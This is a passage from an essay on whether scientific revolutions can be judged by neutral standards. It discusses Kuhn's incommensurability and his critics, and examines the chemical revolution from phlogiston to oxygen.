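# Incommensurable standards: whether a scientific revolution can be judged neutrally

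## Paradigms, revolutions and the meaning of incommensurability

In the philosophy of science, two theories are incommensurable if they have no common measure, meaning no scale independent of both on which to rank them. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, two philosophers then at Berkeley, made the idea widely known in 1962. Kuhn (1962) argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that the great upheavals in science, such as those associated with Copernicus, Newton, Lavoisier and Einstein, replace a theory and also change which problems scientists consider worth solving and what they accept as a solution. If that is right, it is unclear by what standard anyone could judge the change an improvement.

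### The view Kuhn opposed

Kuhn argued against the view that science develops by accumulation. He thought people had absorbed this view mainly from textbooks. It holds that scientists add facts, laws and techniques to a growing stock, and that the historian's job is to date each addition and explain the errors and superstitions that delayed it.

The philosophical counterpart came from logical empiricism, a movement that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and aimed to base knowledge on logic and observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* describes the standard empiricist view, in which scientists evaluate a theory by applying rules of method to the theory and the evidence. On this view, psychologists may study how a scientist comes to think of a hypothesis (the "context of discovery"), but whether the evidence supports it depends only on the rules (the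 "context of justification"). The evidence comes from observation, which is taken to be neutral between competing theories.

On this view, theories change, sometimes radically, but the logic used to judge them stays the same. Karl Popper denied that evidence could ever verify a theory, but he too held that this logic is fixed. For him, a single reproducible observation that contradicts a theory refutes it, in any century and any field. Kuhn's book first appeared in a series edited by two leading logical empiricists, Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap.

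Kuhn's doubts came from historical research. The more closely historians studied Aristotle's dynamics, or the eighteenth-century theory that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, the harder they found it to dismiss these views as unscientific. Their defenders had reasoned and experimented in much the same ways as later scientists but had reached incompatible conclusions. Kuhn inferred that observation and method narrow the range of acceptable beliefs but do not reduce it to one set.

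### From paradigm to revolution

Kuhn introduced the word "paradigm" for a scientific achievement that gives a community its model problems and solutions for a time. He also used it more broadly, for the shared theories, model solutions and standards that guide research in a field. The question of neutral judgement concerns this broader sense. Normal science is research that solves problems within an accepted paradigm. Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles, because the researcher expects familiar methods to lead to a solution and does not set out to test the paradigm itself.

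Ptolemaic astronomy was his short example of how such research can undermine its own foundation. Ptolemy's system put the earth at the centre and modelled the motions of the heavens with compounded circles. It predicted the positions of stars and planets better than any other ancient system. Small discrepancies remained in the planetary positions and in the precession of the equinoxes, and for centuries astronomers worked to remove them, each time succeeding by adjusting the circles. But the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy, and correcting one error tended to produce another elsewhere. By the early sixteenth century a growing number of Europe's best astronomers thought the paradigm was failing at its own traditional problems, and Copernicus wrote that the tradition he had inherited had created only a monster.

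Kuhn used "anomaly" for a result that violates the expectations a paradigm creates. He argued that one anomaly does not refute a paradigm. Every theory fits the facts imperfectly, so if any misfit justified rejection, scientists would have to reject all theories all the time. A crisis begins when researchers lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with its most troublesome anomalies. Kuhn defined a scientific revolution as an episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces an older one, in whole or in part.

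The astronomical example also shows why the choice between paradigms is a philosophical problem. Copernicus' theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and it gained a striking quantitative advantage only with the tables that Johannes Kepler later computed. Astronomers who became Copernicans before then had to find some other reason convincing.

Revolutions can be smaller than this. The discovery of X-rays upset physicists who worked with cathode rays, because it implied that they had overlooked something in their own apparatus, while astronomers could accept it as a simple addition to knowledge. Aberdein (2018), in *Redefining Revolutions*, quotes Kuhn's later remark that a scientific community may have perhaps 100 members, sometimes far fewer. Kuhn's claim about standards therefore covers many ordinary episodes in specialised fields as well as the famous revolutions.

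### The disciplinary matrix

One sympathetic reader, Margaret Masterman, counted at least twenty-two uses of "paradigm" in the book. In a postscript of 1969 Kuhn gave the broad sense a name of its own, the "disciplinary matrix", and described four of its parts, without claiming that the list was complete:

- symbolic generalisations, such as *f = ma*, which members of a field accept without dispute and which allow them to bring logic and mathematics to bear on their problems;
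- models, which range from useful analogies (gas molecules as tiny billiard balls) to convictions about what exists (heat as the kinetic energy of the parts of bodies);
- values, by which scientists judge predictions and whole theories: predictions should be accurate and preferably quantitative, and theories should be simple, self-consistent and compatible with other accepted theories;
- exemplars, the concrete solved problems, such as the inclined plane and the conical pendulum, from which students learn how to apply the generalisations.

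A scientific community shares values for judging theories as well as the theories themselves, but this does not mean that a revolution must replace those values. Kuhn thought that different communities share values more widely than generalisations or models, and he later argued that scientists who share the same values can still choose different theories.

The matrix contains evaluative standards other than values, if an evaluative standard is anything scientists use to judge a theory, including their views on which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Models help determine what a community accepts as an explanation, and scientists judge new work against exemplars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kuhn gives an example from physics. Many people in the seventeenth century objected that Newton's theory of gravitation offered no mechanism by which one body attracts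 another at a distance. Once the theory had become an exemplar, physicists did not object to the same lack in Coulomb's law of electrostatic attraction, and they counted the law's resemblance to Newton's equation in its favour. A community could keep praising accuracy and simplicity throughout such a change and still end up with a different standard of explanation.

### The origin of the term in geometry

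Kuhn took the word "incommensurable" from Greek mathematics. The first definition in Book X of Euclid's *Elements* calls magnitudes commensurable if they have a common measure and incommensurable if they do not. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, Irrationality* points out that the Greek term is *asymmetros*, which corresponds part by part to the Latin-derived word.

The standard example of incommensurable lengths is the side and diagonal of a square. Norton's *Paradoxes of Impossibility* discusses an equivalent version, the sides of an isosceles right-angled triangle. Suppose that some unit fits exactly *n* times into the side and *m* times into the diagonal, and choose the largest such unit, so that *m* and *n* have no common factor. By Pythagoras' theorem, *m*² = 2*n*². Then *m*² is even, so *m* is even and equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Substitution gives 4*k*² = 2*n*², or *n*²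 = 2*k*², so *n* is even too. But *m* and *n* were chosen to have no common factor, so no unit, however small, can measure both lines exactly.

The side and diagonal of a square are easy to compare even though they are incommensurable. The diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long as the side. Kuhn relied on this point when critics took him to mean that nobody could compare rival theories. The analogy only partly answers that objection. Lengths vary along a single dimension, so one of two unequal lines is longer whatever the unit. Theories differ in accuracy, simplicity, range and much else, so the analogy doesn't show that they can be ranked overall.

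Others had applied the word "incommensurable" to science before Kuhn's book. Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist whose work Kuhn read around 1950, used the German *inkommensurabel* to describe different styles of thinking in medicine and natural science. In a draft chapter from about 1958, Kuhn first used "incommensurables" for successive stages in the history of art, then extended the idea to scientific revolutions.

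### Three strands in 1962

In the 1962 book, "incommensurability" covered several differences at once, including differences over problems and standards. Phlogiston chemists could explain why metals resemble one another, because they thought all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry, in its nineteenth-century form, discouraged chemists from asking the question. Philosophers now use the term "Kuhn loss" for cases like this, in which a revolution removes solutions or questions that were important in the older paradigm. How much the loss counts against the new theory depends on whether a chemical theory ought to explain such resemblances, and the two sides could disagree about that.

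Concepts also change, often while the words for them stay the same. Ptolemaic astronomers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicans did the reverse. Kuhn's subtler example was the relation between Newton and Einstein, where the view that science is cumulative seemed strongest. Many philosophers argued that Newton's theory survives as a special case of Einstein's, because the laws of relativity yield equations with the form of Newton's laws when speeds are small compared with that of light, (*v*/*c*)² ≪ 1. Kuhn replied that the symbols in the derived equations still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass is convertible with energy. In his view, the derivation explains why Newton's laws work so well at low speeds but does not yield the laws themselves.

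The remaining difference was in how supporters of rival paradigms perceive the world. Watching a weight swing on a string, an Aristotelian saw a body falling with difficulty, while Galileo saw a pendulum. Kuhn wrote that supporters of rival paradigms work in "different worlds", though he admitted that he could not explain the phrase further. He added that what both parties look at has not changed. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, finds an unresolved tension in Kuhn between accepting a reality independent of paradigms and dispensing with it, but sees strong evidence in the text that Kuhn did accept one.

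Differences in language, perception and standards obstruct judgement in separate ways. If two groups use words differently, they may misunderstand each other's claims; if they see different things, they may disagree about the evidence. Patience and careful description might resolve both problems. A difference in standards could still remain, since two groups might understand each other perfectly, agree on every observation and still disagree about which theory is better.

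### Taxonomic and methodological incommensurability

Over the following decades Kuhn narrowed the term to matters of meaning. Sankey describes a middle period, when Kuhn focused on translation in general, and a late one, when he argued that translation failed only for small clusters of terms that scientists define in relation to one another. This later idea, called taxonomic incommensurability, is that theories that sort things into conflicting kinds can't be translated exactly into each other.

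Kuhn explained the conflict with his no-overlap principle, under which two kinds in a theory's classification may share members only if one includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". The Ptolemaic and Copernican uses of "planet" break this rule because each includes bodies that the other leaves out. Adding the Copernican term to the Ptolemaic vocabulary would place the same bodies under conflicting laws. Kuhn held that a historian can still understand both systems by learning each like a second language and keeping the two apart.

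Commentators adopted another label, methodological incommensurability, for the disagreement about standards that Kuhn had left behind, and they have defined it more and less strongly. On the strong version, which Aberdein quotes from the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, there are no objective criteria for evaluating theories, because criteria such as simplicity and fruitfulness vary with the dominant paradigm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* also gives a milder version, on which comparing theories sometimes means weighing values that develop over time, with no fixed rules to settle the result.

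Incommensurability can be defined as the absence of shared standards sufficient to settle which of two rival theories is better. This covers both a strong version, in which rival communities share no standards, and a milder one, in which they share some, perhaps many, but not enough to decide. Showing that two communities share some standards therefore refutes only the strong version.

Taxonomic and methodological incommensurability can also occur separately. Astronomers who classify celestial bodies differently can agree to prefer whichever system better predicts where a point of light will appear on a given night. Researchers who share a vocabulary can still disagree about whether a gain in accuracy is worth a loss of simplicity.

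Feyerabend used "incommensurable" more narrowly than Kuhn from the start. He applied it to two theories that are "deductively disjoint". Because their terms differ in meaning, neither theory follows from the other, and no prediction of one can logically agree with or contradict a prediction of the other. On his account, "the ball fell down" makes one statement in Aristotle's theory and another in Newton's. Sankey notes that Feyerabend extended the difference in meaning to all of a theory's terms, whereas Kuhn usually confined it to a central group. Feyerabend also attacked the idea of a fixed scientific method, but that was a separate argument.

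### Theory, method and aim

"Standards" is still an imprecise word. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science and one of Kuhn's main critics, distinguished between theories, methods and aims. A theory is a claim about the world, such as the claim that the planets orbit the sun. A method is a rule for testing such claims, such as the rule that a prediction should count in a theory's favor only if the theory's author did not use the predicted fact to construct it. An aim is a goal of inquiry. Two astronomers might share a theory and a method but have different aims if one wants only reliable tables of planetary positions and the other wants to know how the heavens are really arranged.

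Kuhn's paradigm contains all three kinds of item, and in 1962 he wrote that the transition between paradigms must happen all at once or not at all. Laudan's division allows us to ask whether scientists can keep some of the three fixed while they revise another, a question that Kuhn's description leaves little room for.

### Two communities and one chooser

Moral philosophers use "incommensurable" for a different difficulty. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in law and a career in music, and by her own values neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law should make it the better choice, but she finds that it does not. The careers therefore seem not to be equal either, and some philosophers conclude that they cannot be compared at all. This is a stronger claim than the geometrical one, that two lengths have no common measure.

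The woman's difficulty is that her own values fail to rank two goods. Rival scientific communities may each rank two theories with complete confidence by their own standards, yet reach opposite rankings. Further reflection on her priorities might help the woman decide, but similar reflection could make each community surer of its answer. A scientist who values both accuracy and simplicity, and who must choose between a more accurate theory and a simpler one, is in the woman's position. Two schools of astronomers who disagree about what a theory of the heavens has to explain have a different problem, because they lack a reason for choosing that both would accept.

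## Kuhn's argument that rival paradigms have no neutral judge

Kuhn's argument runs through two chapters of his 1962 book, the ninth, on why science needs revolutions, and the twelfth, on how revolutions end. He introduced it by comparing scientific revolutions to political ones. Political revolutionaries want to change institutions in ways that those institutions forbid, so they and their opponents cannot settle the dispute through the institutions' own procedures. They also recognise no higher body that could rule on it, so they turn to mass persuasion and often to force. Kuhn thought that scientists choosing between paradigms are in a similar position, because their usual ways of evaluating research depend partly on the paradigm in dispute.

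The argument behind the comparison has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge a paradigm, scientists need standards that say which problems it ought to solve and what counts as a solution.
2. Some of those standards come from a paradigm.
3. Rival paradigms supply different standards.
4. No higher standard, independent of both paradigms, decides between them.
5. Each side therefore relies on its own paradigm when it argues for that paradigm, and so it argues in a circle.

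Kuhn thought that a circular argument for a paradigm can still be very persuasive. A scientist who takes the paradigm for granted while defending it can show others what research would be like if they adopted it. But the argument cannot prove the paradigm right, or even probably right, to anyone who refuses to make that assumption.

The first three premises do not establish the conclusion on their own. Suppose two schools of astronomers disagree about whether a theory of the planets must explain what moves them, but both care most about predicting where the planets will be. If one theory predicts much better than the other, both schools should prefer it. Kuhn's conclusion therefore depends on the fourth premise, specifically its claim that any standards the two sides share are too few or too vague to decide between the theories. He wrote explicitly that the premises and values common to both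 sides are not extensive enough.

### How a paradigm supplies standards

Few critics have disputed the first premise. Kuhn supported the second with his account of normal science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him describes a paradigm as supplying both the puzzles and the tools for solving them. Kuhn compared the researcher to a chess player who tries one move after another to solve a set problem. A failed attempt counts against the move but never against the rules of chess.

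*The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend* includes among the rules of a science the paradigm's basic laws, its ways of using instruments and conducting experiments, and its commitments about what the world is made of. A physicist who believes that matter acts only by contact will reject an explanation that involves action at a distance, however well it predicts. Such a rule works well for judging research within the paradigm but cannot help decide whether to keep the paradigm, because supporters of the rival do not accept the rule.

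### Kuhn loss

The main evidence for the third premise, that rival paradigms supply different standards, is Kuhn loss, the loss of solutions or questions that mattered in the older paradigm. Kuhn thought both kinds of loss occurred in Newton's revolution, over the cause of gravity, and in Lavoisier's, over the common properties of metals.

A field can lose a solution without changing its standards. Chemists might have still considered the unexplained likeness of metals a defect in the new chemistry, but one outweighed by its benefits. For the standard to change, they had to stop counting it as a defect, and Kuhn claimed that they did. For much of the nineteenth century, he wrote, a chemical theory was no worse for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. The lost question, rather than the lost solution, therefore supports the third premise.

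Lost solutions matter more for the fourth premise, because they rule out one way of ranking paradigms that both sides would have to accept. Suppose the old paradigm solves problems A and B, and the new one solves B, C and D. A school that gives A more weight than C and D together will rank the old paradigm higher, and a school that gives it less weight will rank the new one higher. If the new paradigm had also solved A, both schools would have ranked it higher, whatever positive weights they gave the problems. Kuhn held that debates between paradigms always raise the question of which problems it is more important to have solved. Scientists can answer it, in his view, only with criteria from outside normal science, and such criteria need not be neutral.

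These losses need not last. Kuhn pointed out that twentieth-century chemists tried again to explain the qualities of substances, with some success, and that general relativity explained gravitational attraction. A loss that divides two communities during a revolution may therefore matter little in a comparison made two centuries later.

### The search for a higher standard

Kuhn defended the fourth premise mainly by considering possible neutral ways to judge between paradigms and rejecting each one. One was to count the problems each paradigm has solved. This would work if there were one set of problems, one world in which to work on them and one set of standards for solutions, but Kuhn argued that these conditions "are never met completely".

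Popper's rule of refutation cannot serve as the judge either, since every theory fits the facts imperfectly. A follower of Popper could say that only severe failures count, but would then need a way to measure severity. Kuhn expected that measure to run into the same trouble as attempts to calculate how probable the evidence makes a theory. Some of those attempts require comparing a theory with every other theory that might fit the data, and others with every test it might face. Kuhn thought no one could construct these imaginary theories and tests in a language free of all paradigms. Scientists can compare only the theories they have. He likened this to natural selection, which favors the most viable of the available alternatives but does not show that a better one was impossible.

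If scientific standards had risen steadily through history, scientists could also judge rival paradigms by trusting the later standards more. Kuhn answered that some changes of standard were later reversed. Most of Newton's successors stopped asking what causes gravity, for example, and Einstein returned to the question. Kuhn concluded that the original change had neither raised nor lowered the standards of physics. The reversal counts against a steady rise, but it is compatible with a standard that never changed. A physicist who always followed the rule "work on questions that present theories give some hope of answering" might have given up on the cause of gravity in 1750 and taken it up again in 1915.

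Kuhn argued by elimination, so the strength of his argument depends on how completely he listed the possible neutral ways to judge between paradigms. He gave reasons to doubt that counting, refutation, probability or the direction of history could decide every case. He did not show that nothing else could, or that these methods together never decide a particular case.

In the twelfth chapter, Kuhn also gives a reason for disagreement that is unrelated to differing standards. A new paradigm has usually solved only a few problems, and those imperfectly. For scientists deciding whether to work within it, its future success matters more than its record. Kuhn said that a scientist who joins early must have faith that the paradigm will deal with many large problems, knowing only that the old one has failed with a few. He thought science would have very few major revolutions if hard-headed people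 judged every new paradigm from the start by the problems it had solved.

Two scientists with identical standards could disagree in this way, just as two investors who both want only profit can disagree about a new company. The lack of a compelling argument early in a revolution is therefore weak evidence for incommensurable standards. It may reflect a shortage of evidence, which further research could remedy.

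### Three possible conclusions

The argument could support conclusions of three different strengths:

- nobody can compare rival paradigms;
- people can compare them and give good reasons for a choice, but the reasons do not oblige every reasonable scientist to agree;
- the paradigms' standards differ, but they overlap enough to decide which paradigm is better.

As Sankey points out in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, two theories can always be compared in some way. For example, we can find out which is older or which uses more mathematics. The strongest conclusion must therefore be that rival theories cannot be compared on any point that matters for choosing between them. The second conclusion still counts as methodological incommensurability, since the shared standards do not settle the choice, but the third does not.

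Kuhn's qualifications leave room for some comparison between rival paradigms. He wrote that rival schools talk past each other to the extent that they disagree about what is a problem and what is a solution, an extent he called "as significant as it is incomplete". He described the resulting arguments as only partially circular. He said each paradigm more or less meets its own criteria and falls short of a few of its opponent's. Finding those shortfalls requires applying one side's criteria to the other side's paradigm. Kuhn also thought it sensible to ask which of two competing theories fits the facts better. He remarked that few contemporaries took more than a decade to decide in favour of Lavoisier over Joseph Priestley, the English chemist who defended phlogiston to the end.

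Some of the arguments Kuhn described are hardly circular. He thought the most common and often the most effective claim for a new paradigm is that it can solve the problems that led the old one into crisis. Supporters of the old paradigm already regard these as problems, so the claim appeals to their standards as well.

His example from optics is still clearer. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel defended the theory that light is a wave against the view that it consists of particles. Siméon Poisson, initially an opponent, showed that Fresnel's theory had an apparently absurd consequence, a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a circular disk. Fresnel demonstrated the spot, and French resistance to the wave theory suddenly collapsed. Poisson could work out what the theory predicted without accepting it, and people on both sides evidently agreed that the result counted. Kuhn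 considered such cases extremely rare, but even one shows that a paradigm debate need not be circular.

Kuhn also clearly rejected the idea that shared standards generally decide the matter. Scientists find arguments about problem-solving ability most persuasive, but he said these arguments are not compelling, either singly or together. He added that no single argument can or should persuade every scientist, and that in paradigm choice "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". This last remark follows a claim about what arguments can force people to accept. Reading it as a point about the limits of argument fits the rest of the chapter better than the stronger reading it suggests out of context, that a community cannot be wrong.

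That leaves the second conclusion, that there are good reasons but no compelling ones, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with Kuhn's comments on Priestley. Kuhn wrote that a historian can find people like Priestley who were unreasonable to resist for as long as they did, but cannot find a point at which resistance becomes illogical or unscientific. If Priestley was unreasonable, some standard must have counted against him, and Kuhn evidently did not mean only the standard of Lavoisier's party. The two statements are consistent if resistance becomes unreasonable gradually. But then the reasons available late in a revolution may be strong enough to decide the matter for any reasonable person, even if nobody can name the year in which they became so.

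### Scheffler and Shapere: how can the paradigms be rivals?

The philosophers Israel Scheffler and Dudley Shapere, among Kuhn's first critics, attacked the third premise. They understood him to mean that paradigms differ totally, beginning with language. On this reading, each paradigm gives its own meaning to every term, including the terms for observations, so its supporters cannot share data, problems or standards with anyone outside it. Their objection, as Doppelt (2006) summarises it in *Scientific Revolutions*, is that if two paradigms have no common subject matter, their supporters have nothing to disagree about, and it is unclear in what sense the paradigms are rivals. Replacing Descartes' physics with Newton's would be no different from leaving physics to study the brain.

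The critics also used Kuhn's account of anomalies against him. They argued that if an anomaly in one paradigm can count in favour of another, both sides must be able to recognise it, so they must share at least some concepts.

Scheffler added that two theories can refer to the same thing while describing it differently. Later philosophers developed this reply, arguing that what a word refers to depends partly on its causal connection with the thing, not only on the speaker's beliefs about it. Sankey accepts that reference sometimes changes, but holds that theories applied to the same domain will always refer to some of the same things. This overlap means they can contradict each other, which is enough to make them rivals.

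The objection succeeds against the view that paradigms share nothing, but it is much weaker against Kuhn's 1962 position, because he held that scientists keep much of their language and most of their instruments through a revolution.

Scheffler took Kuhn's main thesis to be that paradigm change is not generally open to deliberation and critical assessment. *Kuhn, Scheffler, and Objectivity in Science* (1974) recounts the exchange that followed. Kuhn protested that his book already gave the usual good reasons for choosing a theory, such as accuracy, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scheffler answered that if these reasons do not depend on a paradigm, people can use them to compare paradigms, which conflicts with Kuhn's statement that the two sides inevitably talk through each other. But Kuhn had limited that statement to the matters on which the sides disagree. Scheffler was right that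 shared reasons make a debate intelligible, but it does not follow that they are enough to end it, and Kuhn's fourth premise denied that they are.

### Doppelt: standards instead of meanings

In 1978 the American philosopher Gerald Doppelt defended Kuhn by giving the third premise a different basis. On his reading, rival paradigms are incommensurable mainly because their supporters disagree about which problems are fundamental and what counts as an adequate explanation. He treated differences of meaning as secondary. Foulks, in *An analysis of Doppelt's defense of Kuhnian relativism*, notes that this allowed Doppelt to agree with the critics that supporters of rival paradigms must be able to communicate, must share a core of meaning for basic concepts, and must deal with some of the same data and problems.

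Doppelt calls the resulting position moderate relativism. The two sides give each other good reasons, but they dispute the standards that determine how strong those reasons are. Equally rational scientists can therefore weigh the same reasons and reach opposite conclusions.

He compares this with a more familiar argument that evidence does not determine theory. For any theory, one can imagine another with the same observable consequences, so observation alone cannot show which is true. Philosophers who think science can discover truths about unobservable things reply that scientists should choose the theory that best explains the evidence, considering qualities such as simplicity and scope. On Doppelt's reading, Kuhn accepts that scientists everywhere value these qualities but argues that a revolution changes how they apply and weigh them. For example, chemists before and after Lavoisier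 all wanted unified explanations, but they disagreed about which phenomena needed one.

Philosophers often object that relativism refutes itself, because if all claims are justified only relative to some standard, then so is that claim. According to *Scientific Progress, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*, Doppelt considered Kuhn a relativist only about a limited area and therefore safe from this objection.

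Doppelt's version answers Scheffler and Shapere, because chemists who agree about meanings and measurements can still disagree about what a theory has to explain. But in one respect he claims more than his argument supports. Moderate relativism, as he describes it, is the view that a victorious paradigm is no more rational to accept than the one it replaced, given their different standards. That does not follow from the absence of compelling reasons to accept the new one. A patient can have better reasons to accept an operation than to refuse it, even though refusing would not be irrational. If the 1962 argument works, it shows that reasonable scientists may resist a new paradigm, but not that the reasons on each side are equally good.

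### Siegel: outside standards and reasons for changing standards

Harvey Siegel, another American philosopher, replied to Doppelt in 1980 and returned to the subject in a 1987 book. In one of his replies, to the fourth premise, he argued that even if each paradigm has its own standards, there are also standards that belong to no paradigm, which scientists can use to choose rationally. Scheffler had made a similar suggestion, and the usual candidates include accuracy of prediction, explanatory scope and simplicity. Siegel thought that without such standards the two sides could not argue rationally and we could not now make sense of their debates.

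The 1962 book offers some support for this. *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend* points to a passage in which Kuhn mentioned commitments "without which no man is a scientist", including a concern to understand the world precisely and by empirical means. But such a general commitment excludes very little. Doppelt answers on Kuhn's behalf that scientists share such standards only in the abstract and that a revolution changes the content of those standards. Even accuracy depends on how large a gap between prediction and measurement scientists will tolerate.

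Doppelt also replied to Siegel that someone has to show that scientists really have outside standards, not just that such standards are possible. Rational debate does not prove that they have them, because a critic can argue, for instance, that a paradigm fails by its own standards, which requires no standard that both sides accept.

Laudan's early work shows how hard it is to make an outside standard precise. In 1977 he proposed that scientists could judge rival traditions by how effectively they solve problems, using a theory-neutral method for counting and weighing them. One of his rules gave a problem more weight if rival traditions had also worked on it. Doppelt objects that this rule gives the wrong answer in chemistry. The problems about weights and proportions that did most to establish the new chemistry were largely unknown to earlier chemists, so by Laudan's rule they should have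 counted for less than they did. A defender of the rule could reply that chemists of the time gave those problems too much weight, but supporters of the older chemistry could have said the same, so the rule itself would need defending.

On this point the two sides are closer than they sound, since both can accept that scientists share some general standards. They disagree about whether those standards are definite enough to rank two particular paradigms at a particular time, and no general argument about the nature of standards can answer that.

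Siegel's other reply is that Kuhn's conclusion does not follow from the premises. Scientists who lack a higher standard may still have good reasons to change their standards, drawn from beliefs that both sides hold. Suppose chemists have always required a theory to explain the colours and textures of substances, and after many decades they all agree that every attempt has failed. They now have a reason to drop the requirement. That reason does not come from a standard above all paradigms, and it is not circular, because it does not assume the new paradigm. The fourth premise could therefore be true and Kuhn's conclusion still false.

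Such a reason may not compel everyone. A chemist who admits the failures may still keep the requirement because he expects an explanation to turn up. Kuhn said that people who resist a new paradigm have this same confidence that the old one will eventually solve its problems. He did not consider it a fault, because normal science would be impossible without it. Siegel's reply shows that scientists can argue about standards without going in a circle, but not that those who keep the old standards are mistaken. That would depend on how long the failures had lasted and what else both sides believed.

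## How far standards changed in actual revolutions

Kuhn presented his claim about standards as a historical finding, so historical cases can count for or against it. For each revolution, it helps to know which standards the two sides shared, which ones changed, and whether the change came before or after scientists accepted the new theory. The order matters because the circularity Kuhn described arises only if scientists adopt a theory and its standards together. They can judge the theory by a new standard without circularity if they adopted that standard first, for reasons unconnected with the theory. If they adopted it only afterwards, something else must have persuaded them to accept the theory, possibly their existing standards.

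### What phlogiston and oxygen explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl coined the word "phlogiston" in the early eighteenth century. He worked in a tradition that traced the obvious qualities of a substance to ingredients called "principles". Phlogiston was the principle of combustibility, which burning bodies were thought to give off. When a metal rusts or is roasted in air, it turns into a dull powder, which chemists called a calx (in modern terms, usually an oxide). Smelters could turn a calx back into metal by heating it with charcoal, which burns so well that it seemed to be full of phlogiston. Chemists concluded that a metal is a calx combined with phlogiston. On this theory, metals resemble one another in ways their ores do not because all metals contain phlogiston.

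Lavoisier reversed the direction of the process. He held that a burning or rusting body takes in part of the air, which he named oxygen, and that metals are simple substances. The two theories gave these accounts of the main phenomena:

| Phenomenon | Phlogiston chemistry | Lavoisier's chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Burning | The fuel gives off phlogiston | The fuel combines with oxygen, and the oxygen gas gives off heat |
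| Metal turning into calx | The metal loses phlogiston | The metal gains oxygen |
| Calx heated with charcoal | The charcoal gives the calx phlogiston | The charcoal takes oxygen from the calx |
| Inflammable gas from a metal in dilute acid | The gas comes from the metal | The gas comes from the water |
| Likeness of metals | All metals contain phlogiston | No explanation |
| Likeness of acids | No common ingredient | All acids contain oxygen |

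Andrew Pyle, in a chapter of Nola and Sankey's *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend* (2000), points out that a chemist could turn many phlogiston explanations into oxygen explanations by replacing "loses phlogiston" with "gains oxygen". He also credits phlogiston chemists with lasting discoveries, including that burning, rusting and breathing are the same kind of process. Lavoisier kept this result but changed the explanation of the process.

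### The evidence of the balance

In 1772 Lavoisier learned from Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, who then believed in phlogiston, that metals gain weight as they turn into calxes. If a metal only lost phlogiston in the process, it should have become lighter. Lavoisier later explained the gain as the weight of the oxygen the metal had absorbed.

Pyle collects the answers phlogiston chemists gave to the problem of why a metal gains weight when it turns into a calx. Joseph Black for a while took seriously the idea that phlogiston has negative weight. Guyton thought phlogiston is so light for its volume that it buoys a metal up in air, which a chemist could have tested by weighing the metal and its calx in a vacuum. Most of the others said that the metal takes in something heavy as it loses phlogiston. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan thought this was "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), and Priestley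 and Henry Cavendish thought it was water. Pyle considers the weight gain a real difficulty for phlogiston but not a refutation. All these answers accept the standard that a chemical theory has to explain weight.

*Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch 2015) cites the historian Frederic Holmes, who found that by the mid-1770s Priestley agreed with Lavoisier that chemists should use weights to choose between theories of what a substance contains. But Priestley had little practice with weight measurements and could not get stable results.

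For a time the experiments favoured Priestley. In 1783 he used a burning lens to heat calx of lead in a glass vessel filled with inflammable air (hydrogen) and inverted over water. The calx turned into lead and the water rose in the vessel, as if the calx had absorbed the gas. Priestley took the gas to be phlogiston itself. But Cavendish had already found that exploding inflammable air with the gas Lavoisier called oxygen produces water. Lavoisier inferred that water is a compound of the two gases, and that oxygen from Priestley's calx had combined with the inflammable air to form water. Priestley himself then repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water (Chang, 2010, *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*).

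In 1785 Lavoisier staged a large public demonstration to show that the weights balance when water is taken apart and put together again. In the first part he passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings, and inflammable air came out with some unchanged water. He reasoned that the iron had kept the oxygen and released the hydrogen. The barrel's gain in weight plus the weight of the inflammable air equalled the weight of the steam that had disappeared. According to Kusch, Lavoisier claimed that a pound of water consists of 0.86866273 pound of oxygen and 0.13133727 pound of hydrogen.

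These figures add up to exactly one pound, but the modern proportions are about 0.888 and 0.112, so Lavoisier's numbers are wrong in the second decimal place. The demonstration convinced many of the chemists who attended, but many supporters of phlogiston doubted the interpretation and, with some reason, the precision.

Supporters of phlogiston could also defend another interpretation. Cavendish held that water is an element, that inflammable air is water with extra phlogiston, and that Lavoisier's oxygen is water deprived of phlogiston. Combining the two gases therefore restores ordinary water. On this view, the iron in the gun barrel gives phlogiston to the steam, turning it into inflammable air. Cavendish remarked in 1784 that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest". He and Lavoisier accepted the same experiments and could both explain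 them, so the experiments did not yet settle the matter.

Kusch points to another obstacle, which sociologists of science call the experimenters' regress. Scientists often judge whether someone has done an experiment properly by whether it gives the right result, but in a controversy they disagree about what the right result is. When Priestley and Lavoisier heated the calx of mercury without charcoal, Priestley held that a careful experimenter would always find some fixed air, while Lavoisier blamed any fixed air on contaminated materials. Both thought the products of the reaction mattered. Such a disagreement can last a long time even between people who share every standard.

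Kusch also reports that Chang's later book, *Is Water H2O?* (2012), describes a trend, under way for decades before Lavoisier, towards thinking of substances as elements and compounds whose composition chemists can find with a balance. Lavoisier's theory suited this trend better than phlogiston did. If this is right, the standard that most helped the oxygen theory was older than the theory itself, and Lavoisier's supporters did not argue in a circle when they appealed to it. Chang's claim is hard to reconcile with Doppelt's view that problems about weights and proportions were largely unknown before Lavoisier and John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory. Cavendish's work of 1766 supports Chang, because Cavendish accepted phlogiston and was arguing from quantities years before Lavoisier developed his theory. He found that a given weight of metal releases the same quantity of inflammable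 air whichever dilute acid dissolves it, and he used the result to argue that the gas comes from the metal.

### Historians' disagreement about shared standards

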